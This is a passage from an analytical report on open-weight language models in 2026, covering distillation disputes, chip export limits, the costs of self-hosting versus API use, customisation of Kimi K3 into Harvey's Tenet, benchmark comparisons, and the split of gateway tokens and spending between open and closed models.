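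That last aim is difficult because a clear explanation helps a student model for the same reasons it helps a person. Blocking accounts is easier, but a determined company can open new ones or buy access through a reseller. Still, by November The Business Times was listing a "distillation crackdown" alongside chip controls as a threat to Chinese model development.

In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. He added that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". US rules bar the sale of those chips to Chinese firms, according to *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026).

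Because of the export order, the public had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 before Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. That left Moonshot little time to train K3 on Fable's answers. It could have used them in the last stage of training, but it could not have built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from them. Earlier Claude models would have been available for much longer. Taboga treats the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved.

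Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House about the remedy and said the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Nvidia sells chips and would gain from that policy. On 3 December Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. His testimony makes smuggling more credible as a general problem but does not establish what Moonshot did.

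K3.1 Pro suggests that Moonshot can improve its models without training them on a rival's answers. The company attributes the gains over K3 to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what earned good grades. Maier reports that Moonshot used this method on hundreds of kinds of task. It takes a lot of computing power.

### Limits on computing power

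Chinese developers have needed less computing power than the leaders to reach a given level of capability, at least when they reach it later. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about 11 times as high, yet GPT-5 scores less than two points higher on the Capabilities Index. Developers that follow benefit from better methods and published research, as well as from any distillation. The first developer to reach a level has to run more experiments, which requires more chips.

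China has far fewer of the best chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November, Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work. DeepSeek says Huawei's chips already handle a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. That frees other chips for training, which is usually harder to move to new hardware.

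A comparison of two sites leaves out the computers that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, which had let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips overseas.

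Slower releases would increase the average lag of open-weight models even if each new one were just as close to closed models at release. Suppose a new Kimi model is three months behind closed models when it comes out. If the next one follows six months later, the lag will have grown to nine months by then, for an average of six. If the next one takes a year, the average is nine months. This assumes that closed models improve at a steady rate and that no other developer releases a better open-weight model in the meantime.

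No other developer currently has an open-weight model close to K3.1 Pro. In Artificial Analysis' late-November list, the second-best open-weight model, Tencent's Hy4, scored 35, 11 points below K3.1 Pro and 15 below Fable 5.1. The other Chinese developers are subject to the same chip rule. American developers can buy the chips but have been keeping their strongest models closed, as Meta has done with Muse Wonder. Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, scored 31.

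## Whether running an open-weight model costs less

A company that accepts a model some months behind the best usually hopes to save money. In August Mozilla put Kimi K3's list price at 30% of Claude Fable 5's, and a company that runs K3 for its own staff pays Moonshot nothing. But it must pay for a server, even when nobody is using it. At most volumes, a hosting provider can sell the same model for less than the company would spend running it. Self-hosting is cheapest only if the server is busy for much of the day and night.

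### The cost of an idle server

An API customer pays only for the tokens used, but the cost per token of self-hosting depends on how much work the server does:

**cost per million tokens = hourly server cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation) + staff cost per million tokens**

Utilisation is the share of a server's capacity that does useful work. For example, if a server costs $24 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour, the hardware costs $2.40 per million tokens at full load. At 10% utilisation, the server produces only 1 million tokens an hour, so the hardware cost rises to $24 per million. If the company also spends $10,000 a month on engineers' time, that adds $1.37 per million tokens at full load and $13.70 at 10%.

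A second formula gives the monthly volume at which self-hosting starts to save money:

**break-even volume = fixed monthly cost ÷ (API price − own marginal cost)**

The marginal cost is what the company pays to produce another million tokens. If it owns the server, this is mainly electricity. If it rents, the marginal cost is close to zero because the rent usually includes power. The server in the example and its engineers cost $27,520 over a 730-hour month. If an API charges $6 per million tokens, the company breaks even at about 4.6 billion tokens a month, or 63% of what the server can produce. If the API charges $3, the company would need 9.2 billion tokens to break even, which is more than the server can produce, so self-hosting would always cost more.

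Few companies can keep a server that busy. If employees work ten hours a day, five days a week, utilisation cannot exceed 30% unless the company also has jobs to run at night. A hosting provider can serve customers in other time zones during the quiet hours.

### The hardware a large model needs

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The actual file is slightly larger because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely. The whole model has to stay in memory because each token may need different parameters from the last.

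AMD (2026) calculated how K3 fits on eight of its MI355X chips, which have about 2.5 terabytes of memory in total. The weights take up two thirds of that. One request with a million tokens of text needs another 15 gigabytes on every chip, which leaves room for about five more requests of that length, not counting other data the software has to store. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post from the makers of vLLM, a widely used free program for serving models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s.

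Running the model requires at least enough chips to hold it in memory, and may require more. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for K3, though Spheron has run K3.1 Pro, which is the same size, on eight B300s.

A company cannot save much by using older chips it already owns. *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared Nvidia's GB300 with the older H200. The H200 cost about half as much per hour, but its system could handle only about one session at a time, compared with 14 to 48 for the GB300. A million tokens therefore cost $4.85 on the H200 and 5 to 22 cents on the GB300.

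Having enough memory doesn't guarantee a low cost either. In SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3*, AMD's MI355X processed 1,622 tokens a second and the B300 processed 6,083. These results date from August, a few weeks after K3's release, and better software may have narrowed the gap since.

Smaller models need much less hardware. DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, takes up about 340 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and vLLM (2026) ran it on two GB300 chips.

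### Kimi K3 at current rents

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports that one chip processes 6,083 tokens a second, counting input and output, when each user receives 50 tokens a second. At that rate, eight chips process about 175 million tokens an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. Eight cost $86.80 an hour, or about $63,400 a month. The hardware cost is 50 cents per million tokens at full load and $4.95 at 10% utilisation.

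Comparing this with an API price requires adjusting for repeated input, because SemiAnalysis measured coding agents, which resend the whole session at every step. Most of the tokens are therefore repeated input, for which sellers commonly charge about a tenth of the normal price. If 95% of the tokens are input and nine in ten of those are repeats, a million tokens cost $1.29 at K3's launch prices of $3 per million for input and $15 for output. Mozilla's 30% figure implies that Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, which comes to about $4.30 for the same mix.

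The table adds $20,000 a month for engineers to the cost of the rented server. The $20,000, the mix of tokens and the discount are assumptions.

| Tokens per month | Fable 5 through its API | K3 from a hosting provider | K3 on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $4,300 | $1,300 | $83,400 |
| 10 billion | $43,000 | $12,900 | $83,400 |
| 50 billion | $215,000 | $64,600 | $83,400 |
| 100 billion | $431,000 | $129,000 | $83,400 |

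The rented server becomes cheaper than Fable 5 at about 19 billion tokens a month, or 15% of the server's capacity. A company with several hundred programmers who use agents heavily could reach that. Renting becomes cheaper than the hosting provider at 65 billion tokens a month, about half the server's capacity. For 1,000 programmers, that is roughly 3 million tokens each per working day. Even if they used that many, one server could not produce them in office hours. The company would have to run some of the work at night or rent a second server, which it might want anyway in case the first fails. With two servers, the break-even volume rises to 114 billion tokens.

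A company that switches from a closed model to K3 gets most of the saving by renting K3 from a host. At 10 billion tokens a month, renting K3 costs $30,000 less than using Fable 5, while running K3 on the company's own server costs $40,000 more.

### How far rents and speeds can change the result

The rent is the least certain number in this calculation. SemiAnalysis assumed between $2.26 and $3.00 an hour for a B300, which gives 10 to 14 cents per million tokens at full load. The $2.26 rate appears to be a giant cloud company's cost of owning the chip, which other companies cannot match. But a company that could rent at $3.00 would break even with the hosting provider at 29 billion tokens a month, or 23% of capacity, which is low enough to reach in office hours alone.

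Rents have gone up since B300s went on sale, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. On Nvidia's earnings call in November, Colette Kress, the finance chief and then interim chief executive, said that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch (call covered in 王 and 谭, *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026). An increase from $3.00 to $10.85 would be about 260%. EconoTimes does not say which benchmark it used, and its figure may reflect short rentals at a time of scarcity, while companies that sign for a year or more pay less. Even for the much older H100, transactions in mid-October averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

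Kress also said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) likewise found that token prices and chip rents had moved in opposite directions over the year. Falling token prices and rising rents are bad for anyone who rents a server to avoid paying for tokens. These trends may not last, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and hosts can also raise their prices, as DeepSeek did in August. A company that buys its servers avoids changes in rent but has to guess how long the machines will stay useful. The H200's results with K3 suggest that they may not stay useful for long if the company wants to run the largest models.

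The speed of the service affects cost almost as much as rent does. At each step, a chip reads the weights it needs from memory and can use them for many users' requests at once. Serving more users together lowers the cost of each token but makes everyone wait longer. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a B300 processed 7,855 tokens a second when each user received 30 tokens a second, but only 2,027 when each received 200, so the faster service cost almost four times as much per token. A small company may never have enough simultaneous users to get the lower cost.

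The result also depends on the kind of work. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* tested an older and smaller model on single questions with long inputs. The model reached 3,504 tokens a second per chip, well below K3's figure for coding agents, probably because single questions contain little repeated text that the server can skip. A buyer who applies the coding figure to a customer-service chatbot could therefore greatly underestimate the cost.

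Good engineers can make a model run much faster on the same hardware. vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen GB300 chips by adding a small model that guesses the next few tokens, which K3 then checks together. The small model is free to download, but somebody has to install it, test it and keep it working after updates. *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (Falconer, 2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which is free to copy but which most organisations pay someone else to run. Falconer recommends a hosting provider for most companies, and self-hosting only for those whose business depends on AI and that have the scale and expertise. He is an executive at the data-software company Confluent, but the figures for K3 support his advice.

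### A model that fits on one chip

The case for self-hosting is stronger with small models. Joshua8 AI's *vLLM v0.16.0 Delivers Up to 20% Higher Throughput on Blackwell GPUs* tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip with 96 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights take up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The chip processed nearly 7,900 tokens a second, or 28 million an hour, with 128 requests running at once.

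In mid-November the typical rent for such a chip was between $1.38 and $1.46 an hour, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects prices from two rental marketplaces. At the higher rent, a million tokens cost about 5 cents at full load and 51 cents at 10% utilisation. Low utilisation wastes little money, because renting the chip around the clock costs less than $1,100 a month. A tenth of one engineer's time could easily cost as much.

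These figures are only a rough guide because they come from one company's test and from marketplaces where prices fluctuate. The Qwen model is also far less capable than K3, but many jobs don't need a model like K3. Falconer says that for tasks such as sorting text into categories and spotting personal data, a small model tuned for the job often beats a frontier model at a much lower computing cost. A hospital could remove patients' names from its records using one machine in its own building.

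### The cost of a finished task

The cheapest tokens do not always give the cheapest work. One model may write three times as much as another before it reaches an answer, and at 30% of the price per token it would then save only 10%. It may also need more attempts, and somebody has to check the results. A fairer comparison sets a standard that the work must meet and counts what it costs to get there:

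**cost per finished task = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ share of attempts that succeed**

Suppose a closed model costs 90 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while an open-weight model costs 27 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. If a person paid $60 an hour spends six minutes checking each attempt, each check costs $6. A finished task then costs an average of $8.63 with the closed model and $10.45 with the open-weight one. If an automatic test can check each attempt for 2 cents, the average falls to $1.15 with the closed model and 48 cents with the open-weight one. These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic when a task is too hard for the model.

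Mistakes that get past the check add to the cost. If one finished task in a hundred contains an error that costs $500 to fix, the average task costs $5 more, which exceeds the price of running it on either model. A company can ignore this expense when the model suggests tags for photographs, but not when it drafts contracts.

Software security is a good example because the models' output is cheap and checking it is expensive. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) measures the cost of finding vulnerabilities with language models. It adds up the cost of generating reports, confirming them, preparing fixes and reviewing those fixes, and divides the total by the number of genuine reports. Confirming a report takes someone's time whether or not it is genuine. If an engineer on $100 an hour spends half an hour on each of 1,000 reports, the checking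 costs $50,000. That is $500 per real vulnerability if 10% of the reports are genuine and $1,000 if 5% are. A cheaper model that raises more false alarms can easily cost more overall.

Pesoli and colleagues want defenders to combine models with conventional testing tools, which can supply evidence that a bug is real and so make each report quicker to check. They don't conclude that defenders should always pay for the best model, and they think defenders need open-weight models to avoid depending on a few providers.

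For simpler work, some companies report little difference in quality. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier ones on business tasks, in a test DevRev designed itself. Dhruv Amin of the app-building company Anything compared using a frontier model for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street". Neither man gave figures for the cost of a finished task. Buyers would need to measure that on their own work, as SmartBear, one of the companies Kulp interviewed, was doing in August. SmartBear planned to move some of its requests to an open-weight model if the savings justified it.

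### Why open models reach production less often

A survey of developers suggests that running open models is harder than choosing them. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla questioned 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those who used open models had them in production, meaning in a product or system that people relied on, compared with 63% of those who used closed models.

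The gap was widest at large companies. Among 954 professional developers, 54% of closed-model users at businesses with 2 to 50 employees had reached production, compared with 73% at those with more than 1,000. For open-model users, the shares were 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that large companies would have done better with open models too if money or expertise were the obstacle, and that companies instead need better tools for hosting and updating these models.

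That explanation is reasonable, but there are others. Large companies are also more likely to have lawyers who worry about licences and executives who don't want to use Chinese models. And half the developers used both kinds of model, so some may have put a closed model into production while still testing an open one.

Mozilla lists the difficulties that 1,411 of the developers reported with open models:

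| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major difficulties | 12% |

Mozilla reported that cost was among developers' main reasons for choosing a model, so cost attracts people to open models and then causes them problems. The answers also varied by region, with 39% in South Asia naming security, privacy or compliance, compared with 18% in Greater China.

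Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who had continued. Both groups were about equally likely to name cost and compliance as problems, but those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems. Many users therefore seem to put up with high costs, while the work of keeping a model running leads some to stop using open models.

SlashData goes too far in dismissing model quality as an explanation. Performance was one of the least common complaints, but 17% named it, which is not very far below the 27% who named the most common one. Developers who had already decided that open models were too weak to try would not have reported difficulties with them. The survey also predates the release of GLM-5.2 and K3, so complaints about quality may be less common now.

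A hosting provider takes over most of the operational work these developers complained about. The published results do not separate developers who rented open models from those who ran their own, so they cannot show how much the 12-point gap would shrink if more developers used a host.

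## Whether customising a model gives a lasting advantage

A company that rents Kimi K3 from a hosting provider gets the same model as its competitors, at about the same price. To get better results, it can train the model further on its own kind of work. Several start-ups did this in 2026. The fullest published results come from Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. The training clearly improved Harvey's model, but within three months general models were probably doing as well on Harvey's own test.

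### Training on examples

Post-training starts from a finished model. In fine-tuning, the simplest kind, a company collects requests paired with good answers, such as a client's question and the memo a senior lawyer wrote in reply. The training program gives the model the question and the start of the memo, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the lawyer's next token more likely, and repeats this for every token in every memo. The model learns to write the way the lawyers do, but it gets no feedback on its own answers.

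Adjusting every weight in a model as large as K3 takes far more memory than running it, because training stores several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Many companies instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two narrow matrices, B and A, and the customised model uses

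**W + B × A**

Suppose W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million numbers. At a "rank" of 64, B has 8,000 rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and 8,000 columns. Each contains 512,000 numbers, so the company trains about 1 million numbers, or 1.6% of the 64 million in W. B × A is the same size as W and can change every number in it, though only in fairly simple patterns. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more computing power to train. The add-on works only with the model it was made for.

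### Training against graded tasks

In reinforcement learning, the company supplies tasks and a way of grading the model's attempts, but no example answers. The model attempts each task several times, and the training program makes the better attempts more likely. For example, if four attempts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7. The program reinforces the first attempt, discourages the last and ignores the two that match the average. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from the task, so the company needs tasks that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

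Code is easy to grade because a computer can run it. Grading a legal memo requires a list of points an expert would expect to find in it, and a person or another model to check the memo against that list.

Closed developers can sell both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. OpenAI has offered the first for some of its models for years, and in 2025 it let customers train its o4-mini model by reinforcement learning against graders they wrote. But a customer can't run its own reinforcement learning on a closed model, because the training program has to change the weights and usually needs the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* says that most leading closed models do not reveal those probabilities. A company that holds the weights can choose its own training method, train the model inside its own product and move the result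 to another host.

### Harvey's costs

In September, Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* that Harvey has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue. For years it ran its product on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These suppliers charged by usage, and in 2026 Harvey's token use rose twentyfold, with a spike after a March update to its AI agents. According to a Bloomberg report that Constantin summarised, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, when it spent $1.50 for each dollar it earned.

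On 20 August Harvey announced Tenet, its own version of K3. Constantin reports that Harvey's margin was positive again by September, after it had launched Tenet and made other changes to how it used AI. The other changes probably mattered more at first. Harvey called Tenet a research preview and said it still had to bring the work "from research to production", so the model is unlikely to have handled much of its customers' work before Bloomberg's report on 21 September. Token prices were also falling across the industry. The recovery shows that a company can escape very high model bills, but it is little evidence of how much customisation contributed.

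Companies can cut costs by switching to cheaper models without specially training them, but any competitor can do the same, so the saving is not a lasting advantage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% by moving work to open models, with a 2% drop in measured quality. AT&T's developers still use the most advanced models for complex tasks such as writing code.

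### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey worked with Fireworks AI, which sells training and hosting for open-weight models. They used about 1,750 tasks, each with a short request from an imaginary law-firm partner, a folder of documents and a list of criteria for the finished work. The lists averaged 50 criteria, for a total of nearly 90,000. Lawyers on Harvey's staff and others hired through data companies invented disputes and case files and graded models' reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Models generated some of the material, and experts reviewed it.

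The model attempted each task eight times, sometimes taking more than 1,000 steps in one attempt. An older Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, graded the attempts, rewarding the share of criteria they met and the number of legal issues they resolved, with a bonus for a perfect score. Among attempts of similar quality, the training favoured those that used fewer tokens. Harvey trained a rank-64 LoRA add-on covering K3's whole network.

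The training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 219,000 chip-hours. SemiAnalysis and EconoTimes give rents of between $3.00 and $10.85 an hour for that chip, which would put the computing cost between $0.7 million and $2.4 million. This is less than 1% of Harvey's annual revenue, though it excludes the cost of lawyers, engineers and any failed experiments. Moonshot had published K3's weights only 24 days before Harvey announced Tenet, so Harvey must either have had the model early or have included work on other models in the two months.

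### What the scores show

Fireworks AI and Harvey published these results for Tenet and the original K3:

| Test | Designed by | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | Harvey | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | Harvey | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | Mercor | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | Crosby | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard law and finance questions | Scale AI | 36.0% | 36.8% |

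Tenet scored nearly twice as high as K3 on LAB, at almost the same cost per task ($5.92 against $5.62). Dividing each cost by the share of tasks completed gives about $30 per completed task for Tenet and $52 for K3, excluding the cost of checking the work.

Small improvements in a model can raise its LAB score a lot because a task counts only if the work meets every criterion. If a model met each of 50 criteria 95% of the time, independently, it would complete 8% of tasks. At 97%, it would complete 22%. The effect is weaker in practice because mistakes tend to cluster, but a slightly more thorough model can still complete many more tasks. That gain is useful to a law firm if the criteria are the right ones, since a partner may have to redo a memo that misses one important point.

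Harvey designed LAB and trained Tenet on tasks with the same structure, so some of the gain may come from learning to do well on that kind of test. Tests that other companies designed, and that Tenet had not seen in training, give better evidence of general improvement. Tenet scored 15 points higher than K3 on APEX Agents, but Harvey ran it with its own "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and files. K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's harness and 67.5% in Harvey's, so training added about 6.5 points and the harness accounted for the rest. Tenet's 6-point gain on Redline Bench does not have this problem because Harvey used Crosby's standard set-up. The difference on PRBench was not statistically significant, and LAB Contracts has only 50 hidden tasks, so two points is about one task.

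Harvey itself ran five tests of Tenet. Mercor independently ran a sixth, an older test of legal work, but it had also helped produce Tenet's training data. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet showed no significant loss of legal knowledge on Mercor's test. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside run of Harvey's benchmark, ranked 44 models in November, but not Tenet.

An outside run would be valuable because scores depend so much on the set-up. The original K3 scored 12.9% in Vals AI's run and 14.9% in Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. Moonshot AI reports that it scored 26.7% in an earlier run by Artificial Analysis. This range is wider than the gap between K3 and Tenet.

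### Decagon, Abridge, Ramp and Cursor

Other start-ups have published less. Decagon says 80% of customer queries run on its own models. That is the most impressive figure, but it does not account for how hard the queries are. Customer-service questions are often short and similar, which suits a small trained model, and the remaining 20% may include most of the hard ones. Abridge, which turns conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes, is still building its model on Nvidia's weights.

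Ramp, which makes corporate cards and expense software and raised $750 million in June, is only considering training a model. Its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said the idea "made absolutely no sense a year ago" but was starting to make more sense, Constantin reports. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and General Catalyst are backing the move towards in-house models, so some start-ups may be training models partly because investors like the idea.

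Cursor has gone further than Harvey. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and acknowledged the Chinese base only after users noticed it. Cursor said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model, and its own training for the rest. Cursor can also see which suggestions programmers keep and which they delete, information that a competitor without as many users cannot easily collect.

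### When general models catch up

Harvey has lost the advantage of a custom model before. When general models were weaker at legal reasoning, it worked with OpenAI on a model trained on case law, as OpenAI's *Harvey* describes. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that by 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and other general models had beaten Harvey's system on the company's own BigLaw Bench, and that Harvey dropped the custom model. Harvey wrote in a post quoted in *Fact checking using AI* that seven models had overtaken the system "in less than a year".

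Bloomberg had a similar experience in finance. In March 2023 it announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. About half of the training text came from Bloomberg's financial archives. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and in comparisons published later that year, GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks tested. Bloomberg could not move its work to a better base model, because it had built the whole model itself. A company that spends a few million dollars on further training of someone else's model would lose much less if a better one appeared.

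General models have since improved quickly on LAB too. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1%, according to Blockchain.News (2026). Tenet's 19.7% in August was the second-best score at the time. In Vals AI's November run, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.1%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose weights anyone can download, scored 25.0%.

By then Harvey had corrected errors in the hidden tasks, and Harvey and Vals AI had both changed the harness, so Tenet's August score is not directly comparable. If Tenet had kept its 9-point lead over K3, it would have scored about 22%, behind five general models. With only 120 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The difference in price is stronger evidence than the difference in scores. Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines that Harvey had no part in training, scored 21.7% at $1.23 per task, about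 a fifth of what Tenet cost in August.

Closed developers are also customising their models for lawyers. Four weeks after Harvey announced Tenet, OpenAI released Astra for Law, which combines GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names Harvey and its Swedish rival Legora among the API customers that will be able to build on it. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey. The 6.2 version of Astra for Law came first in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* with 20.8%, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra. Customisation improved the score here as well, but OpenAI did the customising and can sell the result to every law firm.

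That version of the benchmark gives no credit for work containing a serious invented fact, because Harvey's studies had found that such errors strongly influence which work lawyers prefer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but averaged 1.7 serious invented facts per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. Harvey mentions no separate penalty for invented facts in its description of Tenet's training. A company that trains a model against its own list of criteria risks improving it only on those criteria.

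### Whether Harvey still needs the closed models

Anthropic was a supplier losing business when it reminded investors, in its slide, that Harvey still needed Claude Opus for its hardest tasks, but Harvey's own plans support the general point. Its co-founder Gabe Pereyra said that the models it was training would learn to "ask for help from frontier models or human partners" (Artificial Lawyer, *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows*, 2026). A month after Tenet, OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described how Harvey was using GPT-6 Astra to draft documents.

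LAB does not show that Opus in particular is indispensable. Mercor put Opus 5 three points ahead of K3, but in November Vals AI put the newer Opus 5.5 nearly four points behind K3, at five times the cost per task. Harvey's hardest work may require something the benchmark does not measure. In any case, a company can save a lot of money by sending routine work to its own model and still depend on Anthropic for difficult work.

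### What carries over to the next model

Companies that customise models reply that the weights are the least valuable part of the work. When a better base model appears, they lose the customised weights but keep the tasks, graders, harness and engineers' experience. They can use these to train the new model, which should then outperform the same model without that training.

Harvey's record supports this. In June, Harvey and the training company Applied Compute trained Zhipu's GLM-5.1, raising the share of LAB criteria it met from 85.3% to 91.3% (Morano, 2026, *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5*). By August, Harvey had also trained GLM-5.2, K3 and a small Qwen model. One version of GLM-5.2 searches merger documents, which can run to 80 million tokens. No standard set-up met more than 43.8% of the criteria on this work. Harvey reached 46.1% by giving GLM-5.2 a harness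 that let it hand parts of the search to helper models, and 60.1% by training it to use those helpers more.

A company that customises a model does not have to switch to every new release. In Vals AI's run, K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than K3 on legal work despite its extra training. It also cost more than twice as much per task, so Harvey would gain little by switching to it.

The reply does less to explain why competitors could not do the same. Harvey published more than 1,200 LAB tasks, which other companies, including the developers of general models, can use. It bought much of its expertise from Fireworks AI, Mercor, Applied Compute and others, which can sell similar help to Legora. It used no customer data in any of this training, which protects clients' secrets but also means a rival with enough money could commission something similar. Some of the tasks will also become useless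 for training as base models improve, because a model learns nothing from a task it always gets right.

The next base model also has to be available on acceptable terms. Harvey earns about $33 million a month, enough to trigger the branding clause in K3's licence. If it put Tenet into its main product without a separate agreement, it would have to display "Kimi K3" to lawyers working on confidential matters. Harvey might also need Moonshot's permission to sell the service, depending on whether it counts as a host under the licence. The Next Web notes that Harvey's revenue is far above the licence's threshold for hosts.

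A company has a better chance of a lasting lead if it trains a model on records that competitors cannot buy. A large law firm has decades of contracts, memos and negotiating positions, and Harvey wants to help each firm train a model on its own records. In a trial with the company Engram, Harvey trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 100 million tokens of a firm's files. The model learned where to find information in the files, used 58% fewer tokens and did about as well as leading general models at a tenth of the cost per query.

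The trial used synthetic files, however, and a real firm's are messier. The firm would also have to keep one client's secrets out of answers for another, which is harder once training has mixed both clients' files into the same weights. A general model that searches the files when asked can at least check who is allowed to see each one. Even if the training works, most of the advantage may go to the law firm that owns the records, not to Harvey.

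## Who gets the usage and who gets the money

Harvey trained its own model on Kimi K3 and still uses GPT-6 Astra to draft documents. Much of the market is split the same way. By August 2026, open-weight models handled more than half the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for about a seventh of the spending. Closed developers' revenue was still growing fast, while open-weight developers depended on investors to pay for their next models.

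### Tokens and dollars on one gateway

Vercel publishes the most detailed monthly figures. The May figures below come from its *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), and the June figures come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Kitson reported the August results in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

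| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending | Change in average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | 61% | Not given |
| May | 17% for DeepSeek alone | Under 4% | 65% | Up almost 20% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | 61% | Flat |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% | Down 13.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% | Down 23.2% |

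In mid-October heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put the open-weight share of tokens above 70%, without a figure for spending.

Closed developers can earn more even while their share shrinks. Total spending on the gateway grew by 37% in July, so for every $100 that customers spent in June, they spent $137 in July. About $96 of the June amount went to closed models, compared with about $125 of the July amount. Spending on closed models therefore rose by about 30%, while their share fell from about 96% to about 91%.

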